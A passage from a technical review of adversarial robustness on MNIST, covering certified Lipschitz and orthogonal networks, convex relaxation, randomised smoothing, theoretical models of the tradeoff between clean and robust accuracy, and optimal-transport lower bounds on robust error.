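Ordinary ReLUs and max pooling can also shrink the distance between two inputs. A ReLU outputs zero for both −1 and −5, so two images that differ only there give the next layer the same input. Qian and Wegman's version outputs the positive and negative parts separately. They also replace the maximum of a pooling block with its ℓ2 norm, and add a term to the loss that rewards large leads. Under an attack with 1,000 iterations at a budget of 3, the full design kept 20.3% accuracy. Without the two-part ReLU it kept 15.1%,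 without the new pooling 9.9%, and without the extra loss term 8.9%.

Li and colleagues go further and make each layer preserve distance as closely as possible, because small losses multiply across layers. If each of seven layers keeps 80% of the difference between two digits, the network keeps 0.8⁷, or 21%. The scores of two images at a distance of 6 then differ by only 1.3.

Their convolutions are orthogonal, so all singular values equal 1 and the layer acts like a rotation. Instead of using ReLUs, they sort values in pairs, which changes the order of the values but not their size. They replace pooling with a rearrangement of pixels into extra channels, and they wrap the image around at its edges because zero padding is incompatible with orthogonal kernels larger than one pixel. The larger of their two MNIST networks has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 2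 million parameters.

Li and colleagues compared their network with earlier ones at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal convolutions | 98.69% | 56.37% | 86.38% |
| Orthogonal fully connected layers | 98.71% | 54.46% | 81.96% |
| L2-nonexpansive | 98.65% | 42.13% | 86.86% |
| L2-nonexpansive, with adversarial training | 98.23% | 27.59% | 86.25% |
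| Convex relaxation | 88.12% | 44.53% | – |

The orthogonal network is provably robust on about 1,400 more digits than the L2-nonexpansive one, with the same clean accuracy and almost the same accuracy under PGD. Much of this advantage probably comes from a tighter bound. When Li and colleagues used Qian and Wegman's looser bound in their own architecture, certified accuracy fell to 37.8% and clean accuracy to 96.8%.

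Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the orthogonal network's certified accuracy is 97.0%, less than two points below its clean accuracy. Its training loss stops decreasing once the lead reaches 2.12, which guarantees robustness up to a distance of 1.5, so training for a slightly larger lead might have certified more digits at 1.58.

Adversarial training lowered the L2-nonexpansive network's certified accuracy by 14.5 points and left its accuracy under PGD almost unchanged. At a budget of 3, however, Qian and Wegman found that adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under attack from 20.1% to 24.4%. These figures aren't certified, but neither fell when the number of attack iterations rose from 10,000 to a million.

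This is probably because the certificate uses the steepest slope the network could have anywhere, while an attack depends on the slope near the image. Qian and Wegman found an average local slope of 0.83 with adversarial training and 1.05 without it. Values above 1 are possible because only the individual scores have a constant of 1. A network with smaller leads but gentler local slopes can be just as robust, even though its robustness can be proved for fewer images.

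### Convex relaxation and randomised smoothing

A certificate can also follow the perturbation through the network layer by layer. The set of scores that an attacker can reach has a complicated shape, so *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) encloses it in a larger, simpler set. Suppose the input to a ReLU can range from −1 to 3. The real output for an input of 1 is 1, but the relaxed version allows anything from 1 to 1.5, the height of the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends. If the correct digit keeps the highest score throughout the enlarged set, the image is safe. For ℓ∞ budgets, finding the worst point is a linear programme, and one backward pass through a modified network gives a guaranteed bound on its value. Training then minimises the worst loss over the enlarged set. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter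 proved an error below 5.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. In the ℓ2 results above, a larger version of the method certified 44.5% of digits but misread almost 1,200 clean ones. Training against the enlarged set makes the network defend against score combinations that no real perturbation can produce, which may account for much of the lost clean accuracy.

Randomised smoothing needs no limit on the network's constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, has the network label many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. Moving the image moves its noisy copies by the same distance. For a given p, the worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen, Rosenfeld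 and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote can't change within this distance. With σ = 1 and p = 97.7%, the safe distance is 2. Halving σ makes the digits easier to read, but the same distance then requires p = 99.997%. Showing that p is this high with 99.9% confidence takes about 218,000 noisy copies, even if they all get the same label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that smoothed classifiers have much higher provable robustness than their own. They compare only deterministic guarantees, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong and covers the vote rather than the underlying network.

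### Newer designs

Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a layer that adds its input to its output while keeping a Lipschitz constant of 1. Li and colleagues had to leave out this common design. The layer computes x − hAᵀReLU(Ax + b), where h is a step size. In one dimension, with weight a, its slope is 1 where the ReLU is off and 1 − ha² where it is on. Both slopes lie between −1 and 1 if ha² is at most 2. With a full matrix, the limit depends on A's largest singular value, which Ehrhardt and colleagues estimate by repeated multiplication. Such estimates approach the true value from below, so a strict proof requires them to have converged.

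They tested the design on FashionMNIST, with 30,000 training and 1,000 test images. Their network and an ordinary one both reached 88% to 89% clean accuracy, and theirs was more accurate under ℓ2 PGD at budgets below 1. With so few test images, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the test could miss a small loss of clean accuracy. Ehrhardt and colleagues report only accuracy under attack.

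Prototype classifiers can also be proved robust. They store one or more typical examples of each digit and label an image by the nearest one. As with Schott and colleagues' generative classifier, an attack cannot change a correct label if its ℓ2 size is less than half the difference between the image's distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest correct one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that Voráček and Hein's 2022 prototype method has the best deterministic ℓ2 certificates on MNIST. At a budget of 1.58, its certified accuracy is about six percentage points higher than that of an earlier prototype method.

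Khan and colleagues place the prototypes in the output space of a small network with two convolutional layers, which turns each digit into 16 numbers. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a safe distance of r in the output space guarantees a safe distance of r/L for the image. Lowering L doesn't necessarily help, because it also brings the prototypes closer together, which reduces r.

To limit L, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if its output moves too far. They call the resulting robustness empirical because the penalty gives no guarantee. For example, a network could stretch one direction tenfold and ignore all the others. Random noise in 784 dimensions lies mostly at right angles to that direction, so only about one noise sample in 200 would trigger a penalty set at L = 1, whereas an attacker would search for that direction.

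### What a proof costs in clean accuracy

At a budget near 1.5, a provably robust network is slightly less accurate on clean digits than an adversarially trained one. The orthogonal network's clean accuracy of 98.69% is about half a percentage point below that of PGD training at a budget of 1.5, and the two have similar accuracy under attack. Qian (2021), in *An Ensemble Approach Towards Adversarial Robustness*, compares networks more directly by testing them all against the same four attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 2. A digit counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

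| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 98.7% | 69.8% |
| L2-nonexpansive, with adversarial training | 98.2% | 66.2% |
| Ensemble, one network per pair of digits | 99.0% | 57.9% |
| Ensemble with divided training sets | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The L2-nonexpansive network misclassifies about 50 more clean digits than the adversarially trained one and is slightly less robust, but its robustness can be proved for some digits. That share is at most 27.6%, which was its certified accuracy at the smaller budget of 1.58. PGD alone would have made this network look much more robust, because its accuracy under that attack was 94.4%. PGD may also overstate robustness at 1.58, where it again supplies the upper bounds.

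Qian's ensemble of 104 small L2-nonexpansive classifiers, each of which separates two digits, seems to avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy. For the four hardest pairs, such as four and nine, Qian divides the training images among several classifiers so that each image of a four and each image of a nine appear together in exactly one classifier's training set. Each classifier has an easier task and can give the correct digit a larger lead. No single classifier in the four-versus-nine ensemble is more than 93% accurate, but together they reach 99.1%. Their robust accuracy is 60.2%, compared with 52.1% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

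Qian claims 36.9% provable robustness at a budget of 2, but the certified accuracy is 2.1%. To find a safe distance, Qian shifts the output of every small classifier against the correct answer and notes the smallest shift that changes the ensemble's label. With the proven constant of 1, the label must survive a shift of 2, which it does for only 2.1% of digits. The higher figure assumes that the constant near each image is at most 0.7, so the label only has to survive a shift of 1.4. Qian chose 0.7 because 99.8% of the digits marked safe with that value withstood the attacks. The other 0.2%, about seven digits, did not, so the assumption fails for some images.

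Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from images that lie close to images of a different digit. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their safe distances can't add up to more than D. Training for large leads can therefore favour misclassifying one of them. Qian and Wegman saw this happen when they randomised half of the training labels. As they put more weight on large leads, training accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.8%, but test accuracy rose from 79.0% to 96.0% because the network no longer fitted the random labels. They suggest that the same mechanism causes the loss on ordinary MNIST, where the training images sacrificed in this way usually have correct labels.

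They also recovered most of this loss by passing every image with a lead below 1 to a more accurate classifier. Only 6.9% of test digits needed it, and clean accuracy rose to 99.3%. However, an attacker now only has to push the lead below 1 to reach the second classifier, so the safe distance falls from lead/2 to (lead − 1)/2. For a digit with the average lead of 2.8, it falls from 1.4 to 0.9.

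## Mathematical models in which the two accuracies conflict

Experiments show how much clean accuracy a particular network loses, but not whether a better network or training method could have kept it. Mathematical models can answer this for simple data, because they specify the data distribution, from which one can derive the best possible classifier. Most of these models have two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Many use Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, with Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% and Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%.

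### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, each input has d + 1 features. The first equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With η = 0.03, the sign of any one of these d features matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), which is 99.87% for d = 10,000.

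An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes their means from ηy to −ηy, the means they would have for the other label, and lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a budget of at least 1.

Theorem 2.1 of the paper proves that no classifier avoids this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

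δ × p/(1 − p).

The proof depends on how often the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. On clean inputs this happens with probability 1 − p. Under attack it happens with probability p, because the attacker reverses the weak features and leaves the strong one alone. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, since the attacked weak features look exactly like clean ones from the other class. Let b be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the two disagree, and a the probability that it goes against both when they agree. Then

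- clean error = (1 − p)b + pa,
- accuracy under this attack = pb + (1 − p)a.

A clean error of at most δ limits b to δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound when a is zero. Raising a doesn't help, because it adds more to the clean error than to the accuracy under attack.

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. Above 95% clean accuracy, each extra point lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. The theorem holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, so a larger network or more examples would not raise this limit.

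A second theorem in the same paper assumes a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to p. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds only η to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 2η, so adversarial training reduces that weight to zero.

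MNIST contains features of this kind, at least for linear classifiers. In its experiment on fives and sevens, the same paper also trained ordinary linear classifiers on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, the ordinary classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) similarly concludes that, for any loss that is linear in the features, the conflict comes entirely from the non-robust features.

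The conflict in the strong-and-weak model doesn't carry over to ℓ2 attacks. Reversing 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6, while a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the strong feature to zero, making it uninformative. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the averaging classifier still has a robust accuracy of Φ(3 − 1) = 97.7%. The weak features together are therefore more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the strong one, and a classifier that relies on them has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

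### When ℓ2 attacks cause a conflict

Suppose instead that the features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, written N(yμ, Σ), and that a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x. The quantity y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. It has mean w·μ and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw), so

clean accuracy = Φ(w·μ / s).

As before, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖. Therefore

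robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / s).

If every feature is independent with the same standard deviation σ, then s = σ‖w‖. Let m be w·μ/‖w‖, the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary. Clean accuracy is then Φ(m/σ), and accuracy under attack is Φ((m − ε)/σ). Both are highest when m is largest, which happens when w points in the direction of μ, so the two accuracies do not conflict.

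Robust accuracy can still be much lower than clean accuracy. With m/σ = 2.26 and ε/σ = 1.65, the best classifier is 98.8% accurate on clean inputs and 72.9% accurate under attack, almost exactly what Ding and colleagues measured for their MNIST network trained at a budget of 2. The two accuracies conflict only if some other classifier is more accurate on clean inputs, so a gap of this size is not evidence of a conflict.

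The conflict can be severe when the features have unequal variances. For example, two independent features might have means 2y and 0.2y and standard deviations 1 and 0.05, with an ℓ2 attack budget of 1. The second feature is very reliable on clean inputs because its mean lies four standard deviations from zero, but a perturbation of 0.4 swaps its two class means. The classifier with the best clean accuracy weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. This gives w = (2, 80), so the second feature gets 40 times the weight of the first.

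| Weight on the second feature (first = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 97.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 2.1% |
| 40 | 99.9996% | 0% |

The best clean classifier makes about four errors per million clean inputs but misclassifies nearly every attacked input. Ignoring the second feature lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raises robust accuracy to 84.1%. Giving that feature a small weight k yields higher clean and robust accuracy than ignoring it, because the weight vector w lengthens by only about k²/2 while the benefit grows in proportion to k. Under ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, a robust linear classifier drops weak features completely.

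The weight of 0.2 is close to the most robust choice. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the general formula, and credits closely related results to work from 2019 and 2020. Provided that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the best robust classifier of any kind has weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the number for which τ‖w‖ = ε. Ordinary training on unlimited data would find the same weights if every feature carried extra random noise of variance τ. In the example τ is about 0.96, so the extra noise swamps the second feature, whose own variance is only 0.0025, but merely doubles the variance of the first.

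Kumano also proves that there is no conflict if the data have the same variance along all the directions in feature space that separate the two class means. If the variance takes two or more values along these directions, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited data. MNIST pixels vary very unequally, because those near the edge are black in almost every image, so the result suggests some conflict for digits. It can't give the size of that conflict, which depends on how much the low-variance features add to the rest, and it assumes a normal distribution, which digits don't follow.

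### Unequal classes and a third class

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found that unequal class sizes can also make the two accuracies conflict under ℓ2 attacks. For two normal classes with equal variances, the best clean classifier is also the best robust one, even among nonlinear classifiers, but only if the classes are of equal size.

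Suppose a single feature has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 for 90% of inputs and −1 for the rest. Clean accuracy is highest with the boundary at −0.55 rather than 0, which favours the larger class. An attacker with a budget of 1 effectively moves the class means from ±2 to ±1. The classes then overlap more, so the best robust boundary favours the larger class further, at −1.10. Moving the boundary from −0.55 to −1.10 raises robust accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% and lowers clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1%. This effect is unlikely to explain much of the loss on MNIST, whose ten classes are all of similar size.

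A third class can cause a larger conflict. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, three classes lie on a line, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. If their means are −2, 0 and 2, and every standard deviation is 1, the best clean classifier gives the middle class an interval about 1.8 wide. At a budget of 1, the attacker can push every input out of that interval. Never predicting the middle class raises robust accuracy from 37.2% to 58.9% but lowers clean accuracy from 79.5% to 68.4%. Dropping the middle class also raises robust accuracy when all three classes are the same size, so the small difference in class sizes isn't the cause. Dobriban and colleagues found that the best robust classifier for three classes can change abruptly after a small change in the data or the budget.

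Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, constructed a more extreme case. Their inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 in intervals of length ε. A classifier that matches every label has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero, because every input lies within ε of an input with the other label. A classifier that always predicts +1 scores 50% on both. The TRADES loss leads to the first classifier when λ is very large and to the second when λ is close to zero. With one feature, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are the same, so the example applies to both.

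Which classifier is more robust depends on the attacker's budget relative to the width of the stripes. If the stripes have width W and the attacker has a smaller budget b, the perfect classifier fails only on inputs within b of an edge, so its robust accuracy is about 1 − 2b/W. This is 80% when b is W/10, compared with 50% for the constant classifier. The two are equal when b is W/4, and above that the constant classifier is more robust. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks collapsed to predicting a single class under PGD training.

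In the striped example, an attack moves the input to a place where the other label is correct under the example's own rule. The perfect classifier outputs that label, and robust accuracy counts it as an error. This conflict comes from the choice of attack budget. In the strong-and-weak model, by contrast, the strong feature still indicates the original label in 95% of the attacked inputs.

### Why small budgets cost little

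The conflict can also be too small to notice. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems in which the classifier's boundary can take any shape. They assume that the difference between the two class densities grows steadily with distance from the best clean boundary. The distance between the best robust boundary and the best clean one is then at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners.

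Their result concerns the position of the boundary, but it also limits the loss of clean accuracy. At the best clean boundary, both labels are equally likely, so changing the predicted label of inputs right beside it adds almost no error. The added error per input grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so shifting the boundary by h adds a clean error of roughly h² times a constant. For a smooth boundary, h is at most proportional to ε, so the loss grows no faster than ε² while ε is small. The example with 90% of inputs in one class behaves this way, losing 0.70 points at a budget of 1 and only 0.09 points at a budget of 0.5.

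The losses on MNIST also rise faster than the budget. This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm it, since training problems at large budgets would produce a similar curve.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work that blamed the conflict on overly simple classifiers. Nakkiran, for example, constructed a problem in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, and argued that a more complex classifier could be both. Morris and colleagues describe the strong-and-weak model as another result about linear classifiers, but Theorem 2.1 applies to every classifier. The theorem doesn't contradict their result, because the model's strong feature takes only two values and so lacks the smooth densities they assume. The model's attack budget is also twice the distance of the weak features' means from zero, which is not small for those features.

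The bound is not very informative for a budget as large as 2 on MNIST, because its constant can grow in proportion to the number of features, and an image has 784. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. For 784 features and a budget of 0.5, more than 10³⁵⁰ examples would be required.

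### Too few training examples

In all of these models, the classifier is chosen using the true distribution of the data. Real training uses only a sample, which can leave a network less robust than the distribution allows. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust accuracy can require many more training examples than clean accuracy. They used two normally distributed classes of equal size with equal variances. Dobriban and colleagues explain that a single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy in this setting, but not for robustness. As the number of features increases, the number of examples needed for robustness grows polynomially faster than the number needed for clean accuracy.

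Schmidt and colleagues studied ℓ∞ attacks, but the same effect appears with ℓ2 attacks. Consider an example with 784 features, each with mean y (the label, ±1) and standard deviation 3, and an ℓ2 budget of 9. The best boundary lies 28 from each class centre. A simple way to learn the weight vector w is to multiply each training example by its label and average the results. With one example, this gives the mean vector μ, which has length 28, plus random noise of length about 84. The noise tilts the boundary, leaving it only about 8.9 from each class centre. Clean accuracy is typically still 99.8%, because 8.9 is almost three standard deviations. But an attacker with a budget of 9 can reach the boundary from the class centre, so robust accuracy is only about 48%. With five examples, the distance grows to 16.7 and robust accuracy rises to 99.5%.

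Kumano found a similar gap for a transformer that learns each new task from labelled examples in its input. To come within a fixed distance of the best possible accuracy, it needs one example to classify clean inputs but a number proportional to √d to classify attacked inputs, where d is the number of input features.

These results explain why robust accuracy might be low, but not why adversarial training would lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues offered an explanation for that in 2020 by showing that, in linear regression, training on altered examples can increase clean error even when every altered example has the correct output and one rule is perfect on both clean and altered inputs.

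Training on altered examples can raise the error on clean inputs even when their labels are correct, as a case with three features shows. Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (1, 0, 0) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0, 0). Now add an altered copy, (0, 1, 1). The attack leaves the true output at 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, ½, ½). The model now captures half the effect of the third feature, but it also gives weight to the second, which has no effect. Suppose that on clean inputs the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and that the second has variance 10 and the third has variance 1. The mean squared error on clean inputs then rises from 1 to ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 1 = 2.75.

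Enough clean examples would fix the weights at (1, 0, 1) and remove the error on clean and altered inputs. If this mechanism causes the loss of clean accuracy, more training data should reduce that loss. Raghunathan and colleagues also showed that unlabelled examples can help when an ordinary model labels them and the robust model trains on them too.

### Fitting noise without losing accuracy

A network with far more parameters than training examples can fit its training set perfectly, noise included. Researchers call this benign overfitting when it does no harm on new inputs. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that it can also happen in adversarial training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. Their simplified version has one attention layer followed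 by a fixed linear layer.

In their data, one patch contains one of two signals, depending on the label. The signals have the same length ‖μ‖ and lie at right angles to each other. The other patches contain only random noise with standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. With enough training examples, a strong enough signal and a moderate τ, adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero. For some constant C, the test errors then satisfy

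- clean error ≤ exp(−C‖μ‖²/σ²),
- robust error ≤ exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²).

These bounds resemble the formulas for normal classes with equal variances, where the attack reduces the distance to the boundary by the budget. The clean bound doesn't depend on τ, so in this model adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy much. The data contain no feature that is useful on clean inputs but fragile under attack.

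Zhang, Ding and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once τ reaches ‖μ‖. A smaller τ is enough, because the point midway between the two signals is only 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker who can move the signal patch there makes the two labels indistinguishable, so the robust error is at least 50%.

Training can fail well before that. In an experiment on artificial data with τ at half the signal's length, the loss did not fall. A classifier that used only the signal patch could still distinguish the labels at that budget, so the failure came from the network or its training, not the data.

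They also trained on 1,000 to 6,000 MNIST images, scaling each to an ℓ2 length of 5 before adding random noise. The attack budget was 5% of that length. Clean and robust accuracy both rose with more images and less noise, as the theory predicts. But the MNIST experiments varied only the noise and the number of images, with no ordinarily trained network for comparison, so they can't show whether adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

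Other theoretical results differ on how harmless such overfitting is. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) proved near-optimal clean and robust accuracy for adversarially trained linear classifiers, and that Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result for two-layer networks. But Hao and Zhang (2024) found that regression models that fit substantial noise become overly sensitive to small changes in the input, which raises their error under attack.

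### Which explanation fits MNIST

Under the finite-data explanation, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. On MNIST, however, adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it only with many. This fits better with a conflict in the data, because an ordinary network needs many images to make good use of fragile features. The evidence is not conclusive, because the curves stop at 60,000 images and the loss might shrink beyond that.

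Any conflict between clean and robust accuracy on MNIST must be far milder than in the strong-and-weak model, where near-perfect clean accuracy forces robust accuracy close to zero. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, MMA with a cap of 2 gave most of the robustness of fixed-budget training with no measurable loss of clean accuracy, so a conflict could affect only the last few points of robust accuracy.

At a budget of 3, MMA avoided about 160 of the 207 extra errors that fixed-budget training caused. At most about 47 of the extra errors are therefore unavoidable at this level of robustness because of the digits themselves, provided that stronger attacks wouldn't reveal a difference in robustness between the two networks. Whether these errors can be avoided depends partly on how close real digits with different labels lie to each other.

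## How large a perturbation changes the digit itself

Whether a network must give up clean accuracy for robustness on MNIST depends on how close digits with different labels are. If two such images are at most 2ε apart, where ε is the attack budget, their midpoint lies within ε of both. The midpoint is also a valid image, because its pixels stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker may turn either digit into it. The classifier gives it a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two digits. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, therefore, no classifier can be robust on both of two differently labelled digits that are at most 4 apart.

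Such a pair does not necessarily lower clean accuracy. If D is greater than ε, a classifier can be robust on one digit and still label the other correctly when it is unaltered. If D is ε or less, robustness on one digit means misclassifying the other even when it is unaltered. At a budget of 2, this requires two digits that differ by no more, in ℓ2 distance, than four pixels changed from black to white.

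### Distances between digits

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measures the ℓ∞ distance between MNIST images of different digits. The closest pair in the training set is 0.737 apart, and every test image is at least 0.812 from any training image of another digit. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, two images can be perturbed into the same image only if they are at most 0.6 apart, so this can't happen to two training images of different digits.

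These figures give only a weak lower bound on ℓ2 distances. The ℓ2 norm is never smaller than the ℓ∞ norm, so training digits with different labels must also be at least 0.737 apart in ℓ2 distance, which rules out conflicts only at perturbation budgets below 0.37. Real pairs differ in many pixels and must be further apart, but the ℓ∞ distance isn't enough to determine how much further.

Certificates give a better ℓ2 bound. Li and colleagues' orthogonal network had a certified accuracy of 56.4% on test digits at a budget of 1.58. The balls of that radius around two certified digits with different labels cannot overlap, because the network would have to give any point in both balls two labels. Any two certified digits with different labels are therefore more than 3.16 apart. Attacks suggest larger distances but don't prove them. Roughly 73% of digits withstand attacks at a budget of 2, and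 if they are all truly robust, any two of them with different labels are more than 4 apart.

Most pairs are probably much further apart than that. For example, two digits with 100 white pixels each, 40 of them shared, differ in 120 pixels, so the distance between them is √120, or about 11. They would conflict only at budgets of about 5.5 or more.

### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Counting close pairs overstates the unavoidable error, because one badly placed digit can conflict with many others. Consider three images of a three (A, B and C) and three of a seven (P, Q and R), with these ℓ2 distances:

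| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

At a budget of 2, four pairs of images lie within 4 of each other: A–P, B–P, C–P and B–Q. Each of these pairs includes P or B, so a classifier that is not robust on those two images can be robust on the other four. No classifier can make fewer than two robust errors, because A–P and B–Q share no image and each pair forces at least one error. The lowest possible robust error is therefore two in six, or 33%. Clean accuracy can still be 100%, since no pair is closer than 2.

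The general method is to find the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no image, called a maximum matching. For two classes, a classic theorem of graph theory guarantees that some classifier makes exactly as many errors as there are pairs in this set. At a budget of 1.75, only B–Q conflicts, so the lowest possible error is one in six. At 2.5, A–P, B–Q and C–R all conflict, so the lowest possible error is 50%, the same as always answering "three".

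Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive the same limit as a transport problem. Optimal transport seeks the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here, pairing a three with a seven costs nothing if they are within 2ε of each other, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost for two classes of equal size, then

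lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2.

In the example at a budget of 2, the best pairing is A–P, B–Q and C–R, with costs of 0, 0 and 1. The average cost C is 1/3, so the formula again gives an error of 1/3. The formula also holds for continuous distributions, where listing the pairs is impossible.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens from the MNIST training set. They computed the four million distances between threes and sevens, marked each as above or below twice the ℓ2 budget, and paired the threes with the sevens so that as few pairs as possible were above it. For comparison, they adversarially trained a three-layer convolutional network that was 99.9% accurate on clean threes and sevens, and attacked it with PGD on the same data.

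The network's robust error was higher than the theoretical minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack could find more errors. A shortage of training examples can't easily explain the gap, since the digits came from the training set. Some other classifier would have done better on those images, so the gap comes from the network or its training.

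Adversarial training no longer converged above a budget of 3.8. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that this is because too many attacked digits lie close to the decision boundary. Training can also fail at large budgets for other reasons, as it did in the small networks that gave every image the same label, so the digits alone do not set the limit at 3.8.

The calculated minimum is also limited because it applies to a classifier that may fit those 4,000 images individually. With more images, some threes and sevens would lie closer together, and a rule that works on one sample may fail on another. On average, the minimum for a sample is no higher than the minimum for all the digits people might write, and it may be much lower. Even if the minimum is zero, meaning that the sampled images do not conflict, a network may not be able to learn to be perfectly robust on new ones.

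For ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum was almost always zero. It jumped to 50% at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

### All ten digits at once

With more than two classes, pairs of images alone don't determine the minimum. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three equally likely images, each of a different class. If each image is 4 from the other two, an attacker can move any two to the same point with a budget of 2, but needs a budget of 4/√3, or about 2.31, to move all three to the same point.

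Between those two budgets, a deterministic classifier can be robust on only one of the three images. A randomized classifier can label each image correctly with probability one half by choosing equally between the two labels wherever two of the balls overlap. Above 2.31, the attacker can turn all three images into the same point, and even a randomized classifier is right only a third of the time.

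Dai and colleagues list every group of images, each from a different class, that an attacker can turn into the same point. The classifier's probabilities of being right on the members of a group cannot add up to more than 1. Maximising average accuracy under these constraints is a linear programme, and its solution is the best possible classifier. This is difficult because 1,000 images of each digit give about 10³⁰ groups to consider.

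The remedy is to ignore groups above a certain size, which can only lower the calculated error. Dai and colleagues compared the result with an upper bound from graph theory and found the two close at the perturbation budgets researchers use. Combining the results for each pair of classes was faster but gave a very loose bound. The gap between adversarially trained networks and the best possible classifier was much larger than in the two-class experiments. Overlap between the images therefore does not explain most of the robust error of current networks on such datasets.

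García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, arrived at the same problem through transport theory. They proved that finding the best robust classifier is equivalent to a transport problem with one distribution per class, whose solution gives both the best classifier and the best attack. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, turned this into practical algorithms and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that leaving out the larger groups does little harm.

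### Does separation rule out a conflict?

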